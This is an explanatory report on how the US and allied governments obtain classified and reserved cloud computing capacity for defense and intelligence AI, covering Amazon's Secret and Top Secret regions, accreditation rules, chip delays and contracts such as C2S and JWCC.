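# Government-Reserved and Classified Computing Capacity for Defense and Intelligence AI

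## Ways a government can claim commercial computing power

Governments get computing power for military and intelligence work, including artificial intelligence, by buying machines or obtaining rights over machines that companies own. Those rights range from exclusive use of a whole data center to a legal power to claim priority in an emergency. *State-directed compute* means computing capacity whose use a government decides, whoever owns the hardware. In the United States, some of this capacity is on machines owned by cloud companies, so a count of the world's AI hardware by owner attributes it to those companies.

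Amazon Web Services (AWS) has hosted Top Secret data for the US government in northern Virginia since 2014, according to Defense One's *Amazon Offers 2nd Air-Gapped Cloud For Top-Secret Data* (2021). The site, AWS Top Secret-East, is air-gapped, meaning it has no direct connection to outside networks. AWS announced a second site, Top Secret-West, in December 2021 and disclosed only that it is more than 1,000 miles from the first. AWS says the customers are the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department, plus partners in civilian agencies, research centers and private industry. US citizens with security clearances staff the service around the clock. The cloud grew out of a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) contract under which Amazon owns and maintains the hardware, as Nextgov reported in *Daring Deal* (2014).

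Amazon owns the servers, but it cannot rent them to other customers because only the agencies and their cleared partners can run anything on them. The CIA had also asked bidders to install a copy of their public cloud on government premises, according to *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), a ruling by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears complaints from losing bidders. Ownership alone is therefore a poor guide to whose capacity this is. It is more useful to ask who decides what runs on the hardware, who pays while it sits idle, and whether the company can sell the idle time to somebody else.

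### Accelerators, regions, megawatts and secrets

An AI model that writes text or reads satellite images is a collection of numbers, often many billions of them. To train the model, a computer runs examples through it, measures the error in each result, adjusts the numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Running the trained model means using those numbers to compute an answer from a new input. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, and most of the multiplications do not depend on one another. A chip that does thousands of them at once therefore finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor, which does a few at a time.

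AI models are trained and run on chips called accelerators. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), and Amazon makes its own, called Trainium. Training a leading model takes many thousands of accelerators for weeks or months, connected by links fast enough for them to work as one machine. Answering a single question with a finished model takes far fewer, but the total needed grows with the number of users.

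A company can train a model on unclassified systems, and a government can then copy the finished weights into a classified one. Using the model on classified material requires accelerators that are already on the classified side, because an analyst who wants a summary of Secret cables may not send them to a commercial site.

Cloud companies group linked data centers into regions and run each region as one location. The separate zones within a region make a customer's work more reliable than a single building could (ITPro, *AWS launches its second Top Secret region*). A classified region has government approval for Secret or Top Secret data and no link to the public internet. Amazon has had two classified regions at each level since it opened its second Secret region (AWS, 2025).

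Computing capacity is usually measured in megawatts (millions of watts of electrical power) because companies publish power figures more readily than chip counts. One megawatt can power several hundred recent AI accelerators along with their cooling and networking. CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to AI developers, passed 1,000 megawatts (one gigawatt) of active power in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (2026). Amazon plans to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts to its government regions, according to insideHPC's *AWS to Invest up to $50B in AI Supercomputing for US Government* (2025). These figures indicate computing capacity only roughly, because newer chips do more work per watt and planned capacity has no chips installed yet.

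The US classifies information by the harm its disclosure would cause. Under Executive Order 13526, information is Top Secret if its unauthorized disclosure would foreseeably cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security (GovInfo). The test for Secret is "serious damage", according to a federal regulation (reproduced by CustomsMobile). Machines that handle classified data must be in a facility cleared for data at that level, with cleared staff and no path to the public internet. According to The Next Web, this is why a government cannot simply rent part of an ordinary cloud region for such work.

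### Five forms of claim

The table runs from the strongest hold on the hardware to the weakest. Actual contracts often mix the forms.

| Form of claim | Who owns the hardware | Who decides its use | Who pays when it is idle | Can the company resell it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-owned machines | The government | The government | The government | No |
| Dedicated capacity | Usually a company | Government customers, within the provider's service | The company, above any minimum payment the government has guaranteed | Only to other approved government users and their contractors |
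| Reserved capacity | A company | The government customer, for the length of the reservation | Usually the government, through a standing charge | Only if the contract allows it and the company can clear the machines in time |
| Metered use | A company | The agency, for the hours it buys | The company | Yes, as soon as the agency stops |
| Callable capacity | A company | The company and its customers, until the government exercises its right | The company | Yes, until then |

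A government that owns its machines can run what it likes on them without a supplier's consent, but it bears the whole cost when they sit idle or become outdated. The standard example is the supercomputers that the US Department of Energy buys to simulate nuclear weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA) began running its own cloud in 2013, a year before Amazon's cloud for the intelligence community opened, and senior CIA officials told Nextgov that the two would complement each other.

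Dedicated capacity is hardware that serves only government customers, and Top Secret-East is the model for it. It fits the federal government's description of a "community cloud." *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines this as infrastructure for the exclusive use of a group with shared concerns, which an outside company may own and operate. In the basic service that the CIA ordered, Amazon kept control of the networks, storage, servers and the software that splits one physical machine into several, while the agencies controlled the operating systems, data and applications, and so chose what to compute.

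Cloud providers can rent classified computing capacity that agencies aren't using to other cleared customers, but not to the general public. In 2026, AWS began renting its Secret cloud to cleared defense contractors and research institutions for their own classified workloads, with Northrop Grumman as the first contractor, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026).

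The best public evidence on who pays for idle machines comes from the lawsuit over the CIA contract. Bidders had to name a guaranteed minimum that the CIA would owe for the first year of service, however little it used. Wheeler (2013), in *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States*, recorded a minimum of $25 million in Amazon's bid and $39 million in IBM's. IBM's minimum was nearly double what the CIA expected to use from IBM that year, so the agency would probably have owed a large year-end payment for computing it had not used. Amazon's bid limited the agency's exposure to $25 million, about 4 percent of the contract's $600 million ceiling. Amazon bore the risk of unused capacity beyond that amount, though it could try to recover the cost through its prices.

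Australia has made a much larger commitment of at least A$2 billion over a decade for a Top Secret cloud that Amazon will build for the country's defense and intelligence agencies, as Albanese and Marles announced in *Australian Government partners with Amazon Web Services to bolster national defence*. Amazon will construct three facilities for it, which are expected to be operating by 2027, Data Center Dynamics reported. A state that commits this much money before the facilities exist probably bears more of the risk that machines will sit idle than the CIA did.

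A customer may pay for things it doesn't use under either a guaranteed minimum or a reservation, but only a reservation requires the provider to keep a stated amount of capacity available, used or not. The CIA's $25 million guaranteed minimum assured Amazon of revenue but did not by itself assure the CIA of any particular number of machines. Commercial customers reserve GPUs when they cannot risk finding none free, and they pay even when the GPUs sit idle. An agency may want a reservation even inside a dedicated region, since another agency could otherwise take the accelerators first. A reserved block then gives the agency a firmer claim than its general access to dedicated machines, which reverses the ranking in the table.

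Metered use does not by itself reserve capacity. An agency that rents ordinary commercial servers for unclassified work is one customer among many, and when it stops, the provider assigns the same servers to other customers. Mell and Grance list both this pooling and the metering of consumption among the essential characteristics of a cloud. But metered billing does not prove that the machines are shared. Top Secret-East, the CIA's cloud, billed agencies only for the services they used, yet no outsider could use its hardware, so sorting government contracts by payment terms would misclassify it.

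Callable capacity is commercial capacity that a government does not use now but has a legal or contractual right to claim. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 created one such right, which lets the government place defense orders ahead of commercial ones. Callable capacity could be the largest of the five categories, because it can include machines that companies bought for other customers. It is less useful for classified work than its size suggests. A government that claimed time on an ordinary cluster could start training on unclassified data fairly soon, but it could not load Secret files. CoreWeave has many GPUs and wants government business, but it still needed the defense contractor Leidos to handle accreditation and secure design. When the two companies announced their plan in July 2026, they had not yet signed definitive agreements, and The Next Web expected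 the classified portion to be tiny compared with CoreWeave's commercial fleet.

### From one vendor to several

The CIA's Commercial Cloud Services (C2S) contract began with a request for proposals in June 2012. Five companies bid, and the agency chose Amazon on February 14, 2013, for a term of up to ten years. Press accounts treated the $600 million ceiling as covering all ten years, but GAO described it as the maximum for the base period alone.

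IBM protested, and in June 2013 GAO upheld the protest in part. It found that the CIA had not compared the bidders' prices for one sample task on the same basis, and that after choosing Amazon it had relaxed a software requirement for Amazon only. GAO recommended reopening the competition. Amazon sued, and in October Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims ruled in its favor because he found that IBM had no chance of winning anyway. The cloud was due to begin serving all 17 agencies of the intelligence community in the summer of 2014.

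The Defense Department then tried a single-vendor contract on a much larger scale. The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) was to supply commercial cloud services for the department's classified and unclassified networks, according to CSIS's *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI*. The department issued the solicitation in July 2018. Microsoft won the contract, potentially worth $10 billion over ten years, in 2019 (Gill, 2021, *Defense Dept. cancels JEDI Cloud contract, launches new multivendor effort*), and Amazon went to court over the award.

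On July 6, 2021, the department canceled JEDI, citing evolving requirements and advances in the industry, not the litigation. The law firm PilieroMazza pointed out that the cancellation came only two months after the court had refused to dismiss Amazon's case, which makes the official explanation look incomplete. The department acknowledged in the same announcement, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *DoD cancels JEDI Cloud contract*, that it still had unmet needs for commercial cloud at all three classification levels.

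Nix and Capaccio (2021) reported that officials first indicated they would divide the work between Microsoft and Amazon. By November 2021 the department had also invited Google and Oracle to compete for the replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). The CIA had also turned to several companies a year earlier, when it named five to its follow-on contract, Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E).

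Using several vendors gives the government bargaining power and an alternative if one company fails, but it also tends to increase the amount of dedicated hardware. At the end of 2021, Microsoft was the only one of Amazon's rivals accredited to handle Top Secret data, and any other company that wanted such work had to build and accredit its own isolated system. Spare servers in one company's classified region cannot easily relieve a shortage in another's.

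### Why the agencies rented

Federal policy already favored renting. WTOP News' *America 250* (2026) recalls that the Cloud First initiative encouraged agencies to replace their own physical servers with commercially managed ones. The decision was harder for intelligence agencies, whose leaders argued over it in 2011. The intelligence community could have afforded to build its own system, since it spent $8 billion on information technology in 2013, and a former official told Nextgov that money mattered but was not decisive. The deciding factors were speed and access to the improvements Amazon was already making for its commercial customers. Amazon made more than 200 of these improvements in the year before the cloud opened. Douglas Wolfe, then the CIA's chief information officer, summarized the problem as "How do we keep up?", according to Nextgov's *CIA CIO Opens Up About Amazon Cloud* (2014).

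Wolfe was speaking at an Amazon event and the former official was anonymous, so their account deserves some caution, but it fits what the agencies did. The CIA evaluated Amazon's bid at $148 million and IBM's at $94 million, and paid the difference for the better technical offer. The NSA had its own cloud but still awarded Amazon a contract worth up to $10 billion in 2021 to modernize its main data repository, though Microsoft challenged the award and GAO recommended a fresh evaluation. Around the same time, the intelligence community's acting chief information officer told reporters that agencies were looking to close their own data centers where they could and move the work to commercial clouds. Amazon has since made that move cheaper by offering intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030.

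These arguments predate the AI boom, and some apply better than others today. The CIA's sample task in 2012 called for thousands of "commodity" machines, meaning ordinary servers. Keeping up with new hardware is now a stronger reason to rent, because accelerators age quickly and the cloud companies buy them in bulk and employ people who know how to run them. Flexibility is a weaker reason, because a classified region has few customers and no outside pool of machines to draw on. A public cloud customer can double its use overnight because thousands of other customers are not all busy at once, but a classified region can grow in a crisis only as far as the machines already inside it allow. GAO noted that without automatic scaling, customers must foresee a surge and set up the capacity in advance. Somebody still has to do that behind an air gap, with accelerators that cost far more than the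 servers of 2012.

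## How classified cloud regions are built and kept separate

A classified region runs much the same chips and software as the provider's public cloud. AWS built its first one by essentially copying its public platform into a secured site, as the CIA had asked, according to AWSInsider's *AWS Launches 'Secret' Cloud Region for Government Spooks* (2017). A classified region differs in its building, the people who may enter it, the cables that leave it and the officials who have to approve it. Arranging all of these takes time, so a provider can't convert commercial machines to classified use at short notice.

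### From an empty site to a working region

A classified site needs land, electrical power and fiber-optic lines, like any data center. It should also be far enough from the provider's other classified sites that one disaster cannot disable more than one of them, and close enough to its users to avoid long network delays. AWS gave both reasons for its second Secret region, Secret-West, which serves agencies in the western United States and can back up the older region in the east.

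Outsiders tend to learn of these sites late. Amazon announced Secret-West in June 2025 as a region already accredited for Secret work, according to Nextgov's *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers* (2025), and opened it in October. Most of the construction probably happened before the announcement.

The construction rules come from Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705, which governs sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the spaces where people may handle intelligence that needs extra protection because of how an agency obtained it. Before work begins, the builder submits a construction security plan to an accrediting official, who later decides whether the space may open. The plan covers who may work on the site, how materials reach it and how guards will stop anyone from hiding a listening device in the walls.

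The finished shell has to show traces of any forced entry and keep speech from carrying outside. Builders keep openings for pipes, ducts and cables to a minimum and put steel bars across the large ones. Alarms cover the space when nobody is in it. Specialists assess whether an eavesdropper could reconstruct data from the faint electromagnetic signals from electronic equipment, and they may ask for shielding or a wider guarded zone around the building. The accrediting official then inspects the result. ICD 705 applies to compartmented intelligence, much of which is Top Secret, while ordinary Secret material has less strict storage rules. AWS nevertheless says it built the Secret-West data centers to intelligence community directives.

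Operators need security clearances, and a background investigation can take many months, so a provider has to recruit well before a region opens. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Spend $50 Billion to Expand AI Services to US Agencies* (2025) lists employee nationality among the standards for Amazon's government facilities, along with data handling and isolation from commercial projects. A commercial operator can return a failed drive to the manufacturer, but a drive that has held Secret files has to stay under control until it is destroyed.

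Ordinary cloud regions share some central services, such as the system that checks who a customer is. A classified region can't depend on a service outside its walls, so the provider installs a complete second set of these services inside. Users reach the region over government networks. The Secret Internet Protocol Router Network (SIPRNet) carries Secret traffic, and the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS) carries Top Secret traffic. Where a line crosses unguarded ground, NSA-certified equipment encrypts the data at one end and decrypts it at the other. AWS also sells dedicated high-bandwidth links from a customer's own network into its Secret regions. An air-gapped region may therefore have many connections, but only to other classified systems.

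Users also need an approved room to work in, which small contractors often lack. In an AWS blog post, Crump and McCarty write that McCarty's company, Westway Services Group, supplies such rooms to contractors as an alternative to the large upfront and ongoing expense of having their own secure facility.

### Permission to operate

The computers inside an approved building need a separate authorization. For intelligence systems, ICD 503 assigns that decision to an authorizing official, a senior officer who weighs the risk of running the system and, if it is acceptable, signs an authorization to operate. Assessors first test the system against NIST Special Publication 800-53, a long catalog of security controls for matters ranging from passwords and activity logs to disaster recovery. AWS cited the fourth revision of that catalog when it opened Top Secret-West. The official may accept known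 weaknesses if the operator has a plan to fix them, and may withdraw the authorization later. Because the decision is a judgment about risk, two agencies can look at the same test results and disagree.

Unclassified clouds go through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which sets Low, Moderate and High standards based on how much harm a breach would do. Agencies can reuse one another's FedRAMP assessments, so a provider doesn't have to start again with each customer.

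The Defense Department adds its own scale of Impact Levels (IL). IL2 covers public and other low-sensitivity data. IL4 covers controlled unclassified information, such as technical data under export restrictions. IL5 covers more sensitive controlled unclassified information, as well as unclassified national security systems. IL6 covers classified data up to Secret. The department merged the former levels 1 and 3 into adjacent levels, and the scale stops at Secret because the intelligence community handles Top Secret approvals.

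| Data | Main approvals | Amazon's regions and opening years |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified, including controlled information | FedRAMP High; IL4 and IL5 | GovCloud (US-West), 2011; GovCloud (US-East), 2018 |
| Secret | IL6; ICD 503 | Secret-East, 2017; Secret-West, 2025 |
| Top Secret | ICD 503 | Top Secret-East, 2014; Top Secret-West, 2021 |

A region's approval doesn't extend to everything a provider later installs there, so a model can be technically ready for a region but still off limits to users. AWS publishes a list of the services with IL6 authorization in its Secret cloud. In GovCloud, Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro and a group of AI models reached FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 only in June 2026, according to AWS (2026).

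Amazon's new service for defense contractors, AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, for example, involves two approvals. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) first gave the service a provisional authorization at IL6, a central finding that the cloud is fit for Secret data. Each contractor then needs approval from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which supervises companies that hold classified material. Finally, according to Amazon, the contractor sets up a private network link from its own secure facility.

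Amazon says a contractor can have a new classified environment in days, whereas buying hardware and fitting out a facility typically took months. Amazon is selling the service, but the claim is plausible because the contractor uses a facility that someone else has already built. Dave Levy, who runs Amazon's public sector cloud business, told Washington Technology that the work with DISA and DCSA to reach this point had taken years.

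Some data needs further approval even at the same level of secrecy. Restricted Data is a legal category for information about nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material, and a machine approved for Secret data is not automatically approved for it. In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, opened a cloud with Amazon for data that is both Secret and Restricted. According to NNSA (2026), it was the first cloud authorized for such data across the whole nuclear enterprise, and the agency's laboratories and plants will use it for engineering, simulation and data analysis. NNSA gave no figure for the cloud's computing capacity. Each extra category like this can divide classified machines into smaller groups, each open to fewer users.

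### GovCloud and its neighbors

GovCloud is an unclassified government region that customers reach over the public internet. It holds nothing above controlled unclassified information. Amazon keeps it physically and logically separate from the commercial cloud, according to heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies*. Logical separation means that the software and accounts are separate too, so a commercial login does not work there. According to AWS (2026), AI models on GovCloud run entirely within GovCloud's boundary, and AWS operators have no access to the machines processing the data.

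Private companies can also rent GovCloud. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 became available there in September 2026, Amazon marketed it to "regulated industry customers" (AWS, *Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's new frontier model is now available*, 2026). Defense manufacturers or other private firms are presumably using some of GovCloud's accelerators at any given moment, and an agency that rents there by the hour pays for metered use of a pool with restricted access. Counting all of GovCloud as state-directed compute would therefore overstate the government's share.

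Since June 2026, agencies and other GovCloud customers have been able to reserve accelerators up to eight weeks ahead, for as long as six months, in clusters of one to 64 servers, according to AWS (2026). Each server holds eight Nvidia chips, so the largest cluster has 512. That is plenty for adapting an existing model or handling a surge in questions from analysts, but far too few to train a leading model. AWS describes the service as suited to short training runs, prototypes and surges in demand.

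Oracle and Google now compete with Amazon and Microsoft in the classified market. Oracle sells isolated regions built roughly like Amazon's. Google sells an air-gapped cloud that customers can install in their own buildings and run without any connection to Google. Smaller, rugged versions of such equipment can go to a base or a ship.

Amazon's AI Factories also put its AI infrastructure in a data center that the customer already has, and they have been able to run Anthropic's Claude models since December 2026, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). The announcement was aimed at regulated industries generally, so it is not evidence of classified use. For an agency with a spare accredited building, this arrangement could avoid the slowest part of the process, but the agency would have fewer machines to draw on than a region provides.

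### Moving software and data across the gap

Software for a classified region usually starts on the unclassified side. Engineers there package the new version with every component it relies on, because it cannot download missing pieces later. They check the digital signatures to see whether anyone has altered the files, and scan for malicious code. Then they carry the package across on a disc or drive, or send it through a one-way link.

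In the simplest kind of one-way link, often called a data diode, the unclassified end has a light source and the classified end has a sensor. With no return path, secrets cannot leak back through the link, whatever goes wrong with the software. The receiving computer also cannot report missing data, so the sender often has to transmit everything more than once. Staff on the classified side check the software package again, test it and install it.

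Outside software makers have to get their products through the same process. According to AWS, intelligence customers could choose from 170 products by 30 vendors when Amazon opened its software marketplace in the Secret region. That was a small fraction of the public catalog. An agency that moves into a classified cloud may not find the tools its programmers normally use.

Moving data out of a classified region is harder than moving it in. Someone has to check that an outgoing file contains nothing classified, and such information can be hidden in the file's metadata or in the pixels of an image. Agencies use filtering systems called cross-domain solutions, which allow only certain formats through and often send doubtful files to a human reviewer. An AI model can memorize parts of its training data, so an agency that trains one on Secret files has good reason to treat the model as Secret.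 Improvements made in a classified region therefore tend to stay there.

Moving a finished model into a classified region is comparatively easy. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive or can be sent over a one-way link at 10 gigabits per second in about 13 minutes. Completing the security checks, getting approvals and putting hardware in place on the classified side take far longer.

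Public dates suggest that the wait for AI models in classified regions is days or weeks, far shorter than the wait for chips. Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, was already in the Top Secret cloud in January 2025, when AWS promised more AI services for its classified regions that year. Bedrock reached the Secret-East region on November 22, 2025, with a government version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025). The ordinary version of Sonnet 4.5 had reached GovCloud 12 days earlier (AWS, 2025). The two versions are different products, so the comparison is rough.

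### Spare machines and late chips

AWS tells prospective customers of its Secret region that they can start hundreds or thousands of servers in minutes. Because a classified region has so few customers, it can provide this only by holding a lot of spare hardware.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that each customer needs 100 machines on average, that demand typically swings by 50 machines either way (a standard deviation of 50), and that the provider wants enough machines to cover a swing three times that size. If the customers' swings are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and the total swing grows only with the square root of the number of customers. For N customers the provider needs

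100 × N + 150 × √N machines.

If customers' swings in demand are unrelated, a provider with 10,000 customers would need 1,015,000 machines, 1.5 percent more than average demand. With 18 customers, the number of agencies in the US intelligence community, it would need about 2,436, which is 35 percent more than average. But the agencies' swings are probably related, since a war or a terrorist attack would make all of them busy at once. If all their peaks coincide, the provider would need 4,500 machines, two and a half times average demand.

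The numbers are invented, and real agencies differ enormously in size, but the effect would probably run in the same direction. The provider can buy the extra machines and leave them idle most of the time, or it can buy fewer and make agencies wait during a crisis. Idle machines behind an air gap are stranded capacity, because commercial customers can't use them, even though they might pay well to. A classified region also can't borrow commercial servers, because they would first need to move into the accredited building, join its networks and pass its checks.

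Operators can reduce idle time by running training jobs in quiet hours and pausing them when analysts need the machines, provided that somebody has classified training to do. A provider can also admit more customers, as Amazon has done with Secret Cloud for Industry. Contractors' engineering work probably peaks at different times from intelligence work, so adding it should even out demand and leave less hardware idle, although Amazon has not presented the service as a way to do this.

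Classified regions have sometimes expanded slowly. The Secret region opened in 2017 but gained its third availability zone, a separate group of data centers within the region, only in July 2024, according to AWS (2024). The third zone improved reliability as well as adding space. Many databases keep several copies of their data and accept a change only when a majority of the copies have recorded it. With a copy in each of three zones, a database can lose any one zone and still have a majority.

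New accelerators have also tended to reach government regions late. Amazon began offering Nvidia's H100 chips commercially on July 26, 2023 (AWS, 2023), and in its Secret region on August 15, 2024 (AWS, 2024). It began offering the newer B200 commercially on May 15, 2025 (AWS, *Amazon EC2 P6-B200 instances powered by NVIDIA B200 GPUs now generally available*, 2025), and announced it for GovCloud (US-West) almost a year later (AWS, 2026).

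| Nvidia chip | First commercial sale by AWS | Government region | Date there | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | July 26, 2023 | Secret | August 15, 2024 | 386 days |
| B200 | May 15, 2025 | GovCloud (US-West) | May 6, 2026 | 356 days |
| B300 | November 18, 2025 | GovCloud (US-East) | By May 2026 | About six months at most |

Security is probably only part of the reason for this delay. New chips are scarce, and Amazon has to decide which regions get them first, so commercial regions wait too, sometimes longer than a government one. Amazon began offering the B300 chip in November 2025, when AWS published *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs are now available* (2025). The list of regions in AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances are now available in the US East* (2026) indicates that GovCloud (US-East) had the chip before Amazon's big commercial region in Northern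 Virginia did.

GovCloud's record may also be a poor guide to the classified regions, which have stricter rules. The H100 is the only chip here that allows a clean comparison for a Secret region, and none does for Top Secret. According to AWS (2025), the Secret region also received Nvidia's L4 in February 2025, a much smaller chip suited to jobs such as translation and image analysis. As of early December 2026, Amazon does not appear to have announced any chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, for its Secret or Top Secret regions, although it may install hardware there without announcing it.

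A year's delay matters when chips improve this quickly. Amazon rates its B200 servers at up to twice the performance of the previous generation, and they went on commercial sale nine months after the Secret region received its H100s. A launch notice also shows only that a chip is present. Calculating how much capacity is stranded would require knowing how many chips Amazon installed and how heavily they are used.

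### Amazon's $50 billion expansion

In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers. The plan would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its GovCloud, Secret and Top Secret regions, using both Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's. That is more capacity than CoreWeave's active fleet had in early 2026. Amazon's planned investment comes to about $38 million per megawatt, several times the usual cost of a data center's building and electrical equipment, so it probably includes the chips.

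Amazon said it would break ground in 2026 but, as MeriTalk noted at the time, gave no locations or detailed construction schedule. On June 30, 2026, Levy repeated both figures at a conference in Washington and described 1.3 gigawatts as the goal. No named site or groundbreaking appears to have become public by early December. Because Amazon also announced Secret-West late, this is weak evidence of a delay, but outsiders can't confirm that the company has started.

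"Up to" is a limit Amazon set for itself, and no agency has publicly promised to buy the capacity. How Amazon will divide it is even less certain. If three quarters went to GovCloud, the classified regions would gain about 325 megawatts, and private firms could rent some of the GovCloud share. If most of it went to Secret and Top Secret regions, the plan would add a very large amount of computing power that only the government and its cleared partners can use. Amazon may not have decided yet, and it has a strong reason to wait, because a server that has never held classified data can still go to whichever region has paying customers.

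### Britain and Australia

Smaller allies have fewer agencies to share the cost of spare machines, and both Britain and Australia have turned to Amazon. In 2021 the press reported that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had arranged for a high-security Amazon cloud that MI5 and MI6, the domestic and foreign intelligence services, would also use. The data would stay in Britain. Sharing one system makes sense given the arithmetic above, because three separate clouds would each need their own reserve.

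Australia's government has been more open and announced its planned Top Secret cloud itself. Defense and intelligence agencies will share the cloud, which widens the pool of users, and its three sites would allow the kind of majority arrangement that Amazon's American Secret region lacked until 2024. The cloud will still have far fewer users than the American regions. Its peaks in demand are also likely to coincide with those of Australia's allies, so Australia could not count on borrowing foreign capacity in a crisis, even if the law and the networks allowed it.

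## The contracts that buy cloud capacity for defense and intelligence

US defense agencies buy cloud capacity from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft by placing orders under a few large agreements, rather than negotiating each purchase from scratch. Most of these agreements have headline values in the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, but those values are mostly upper limits, not measures of how much computing power the military has bought. The Defense Department's main agreement, JWCC, has a limit of $9 billion, and by September 2026 the department had legally committed only a little over $1 billion under it.

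### From a unit's request to a bill

These agreements are usually indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity (IDIQ) contracts, which the government uses when it cannot predict how much it will need or when. Federal Compass' *HC105023D0005*, an entry in a commercial database of contracts, describes an IDIQ as a master agreement under which buying offices place task orders as needed. The master agreement sets the legal terms, the security rules and the basis for prices. It also sets a maximum for all orders combined and a minimum, often tiny, that the government guarantees. Each task order is a separate purchase with its own funding.

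Suppose an Army maintenance unit wants an AI model to search its repair manuals, some of which are Secret. To place a JWCC order, the unit starts with an interview process in DISA's online system (DISA, 2024). It has to work out which services it needs, for how long, at what classification level and on what budget. A contracting officer, the official authorized to commit the government's money, turns these requirements into a request that vendors can answer.

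When several companies hold the same IDIQ contract, the officer must normally give all of them a fair opportunity to compete for each order above a small threshold. NASA's *Example Ordering Guide for SEWP VI CHs*, written for a different contract, puts that threshold at $10,000. The officer compares the proposals and prices, makes the award and tells the losers why they lost. Some losers may then protest. The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, describes these general steps in a 2026 ordering guide for other contracts that follow the same federal rules (GSA, 2026). A JWCC order takes 45 business days on average, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications professionals. The unit can use its own contracting office instead of DISA's for an extra fee of 1 percent.

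The Department of Defense's *Solicitation/Contract/Order for Commercial Items* (2022), which is Amazon's JWCC contract, sets a fixed price per unit of service but no fixed quantity, so payment depends on use. If the Army unit's order allows up to $1 million and a suitable server costs $50 an hour, the unit owes $50,000 for 1,000 hours of use in the first month. It owes nothing for servers in the second month if nobody runs one. When the total reaches $750,000, Amazon must warn the contracting officer and forecast the next 30 days of use. Amazon must stop service before the total passes $1 million unless the officer adds money. The unit can quit at any point without a penalty, and the government takes back any money left unused when the order ends.

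### Ceiling, minimum, obligation and spending

A contract like this has several dollar figures attached to it, and they differ greatly. For example, a hypothetical contract might have a $100 million ceiling, under which agencies have placed $10 million in orders.

| Figure | Amount | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | $100 million | The most that agencies may order |
| Guaranteed minimum | $100,000 | The least that the government must order |
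| Orders, with all options | $10 million | What agencies would pay if they took up every option and used everything |
| Obligations | $4 million | Money that agencies have legally committed so far |
| Spending | $3 million | What the vendor has billed for actual use |

None of these sums reserves a machine, and using them to estimate capacity can mislead. Suppose the agencies did all their spending in one year, on accelerators that rent for $4 an hour. Running one accelerator nonstop for that year would cost about $35,000, so $3 million would pay for about 86 of them. An estimate based on the ceiling would be about 2,850, which is 33 times too many. Even 86 is too high if part of the money went to storage, software or a help desk, as it usually does.

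In real orders, the gap between potential value and obligated money can be wider. On May 22, 2025, DISA placed a JWCC order with Amazon worth up to $28.6 million by November 2028, according to *HC105023D0005-HC105025F0022*, an entry in HigherGov, another commercial database. The part of the order running to May 2026 was worth $4.3 million, and at the time of the award the government had obligated $295,300, about 1 percent of the potential total. It has presumably added money since, because agencies often fund orders in installments. A Navy agreement with Amazon from December 2022 was valued at $723.9 million, but the Navy obligated no money when it signed, Defense Daily reported.

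In cloud contracts, the label "firm-fixed-price" in award notices can mean a fixed price per unit rather than a fixed total bill. A $74.1 million Navy order from January 2025, which was not a JWCC order, carried this label. EnvZone's *Amazon Web Services Awarded $74M to Provide Essential Cloud Services for Naval* (2025) lists 70.2 million units of cloud consumption and support in GovCloud and 3.9 million units of Amazon's software marketplace. The units add up to 74.1 million, so each is apparently one dollar of credit. The purchase was much like a prepaid card, and the notice gives no number of servers because the order did not fix one. The Air Force's $581.3 million award to Amazon for Cloud One, its shared cloud program, has the same label in ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*, but the label alone does not show that the Air Force will pay the full amount.

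### JWCC since 2022

After JEDI collapsed, the Defense Department awarded JWCC to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022 (Lopez, 2022, *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*). The four companies share a $9 billion ceiling. Amazon's contract lists the full $9 billion as its total award amount, so adding up the four contracts would wrongly give $36 billion.

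Under JWCC, the government guaranteed each of the four companies only $100,000 over the life of the contract. The CIA had guaranteed Amazon $25 million for a single year in 2013. JWCC therefore leaves the vendors with almost all the risk that their machines will sit idle. They probably accepted this because they wanted the military as a customer, and because by 2022 some of them already had classified regions that the intelligence agencies were using.

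JWCC's three-year base period ended on December 7, 2025, and the government alone decides whether to use the contract's two option years. The second would run from December 8, 2026 to December 7, 2027. Fortune (2022) reported an estimated completion date of June 2028, which probably allows for the six-month extension that federal contracts often include. Orders can outlast the contract by up to a year, so some JWCC computing could continue into late 2028.

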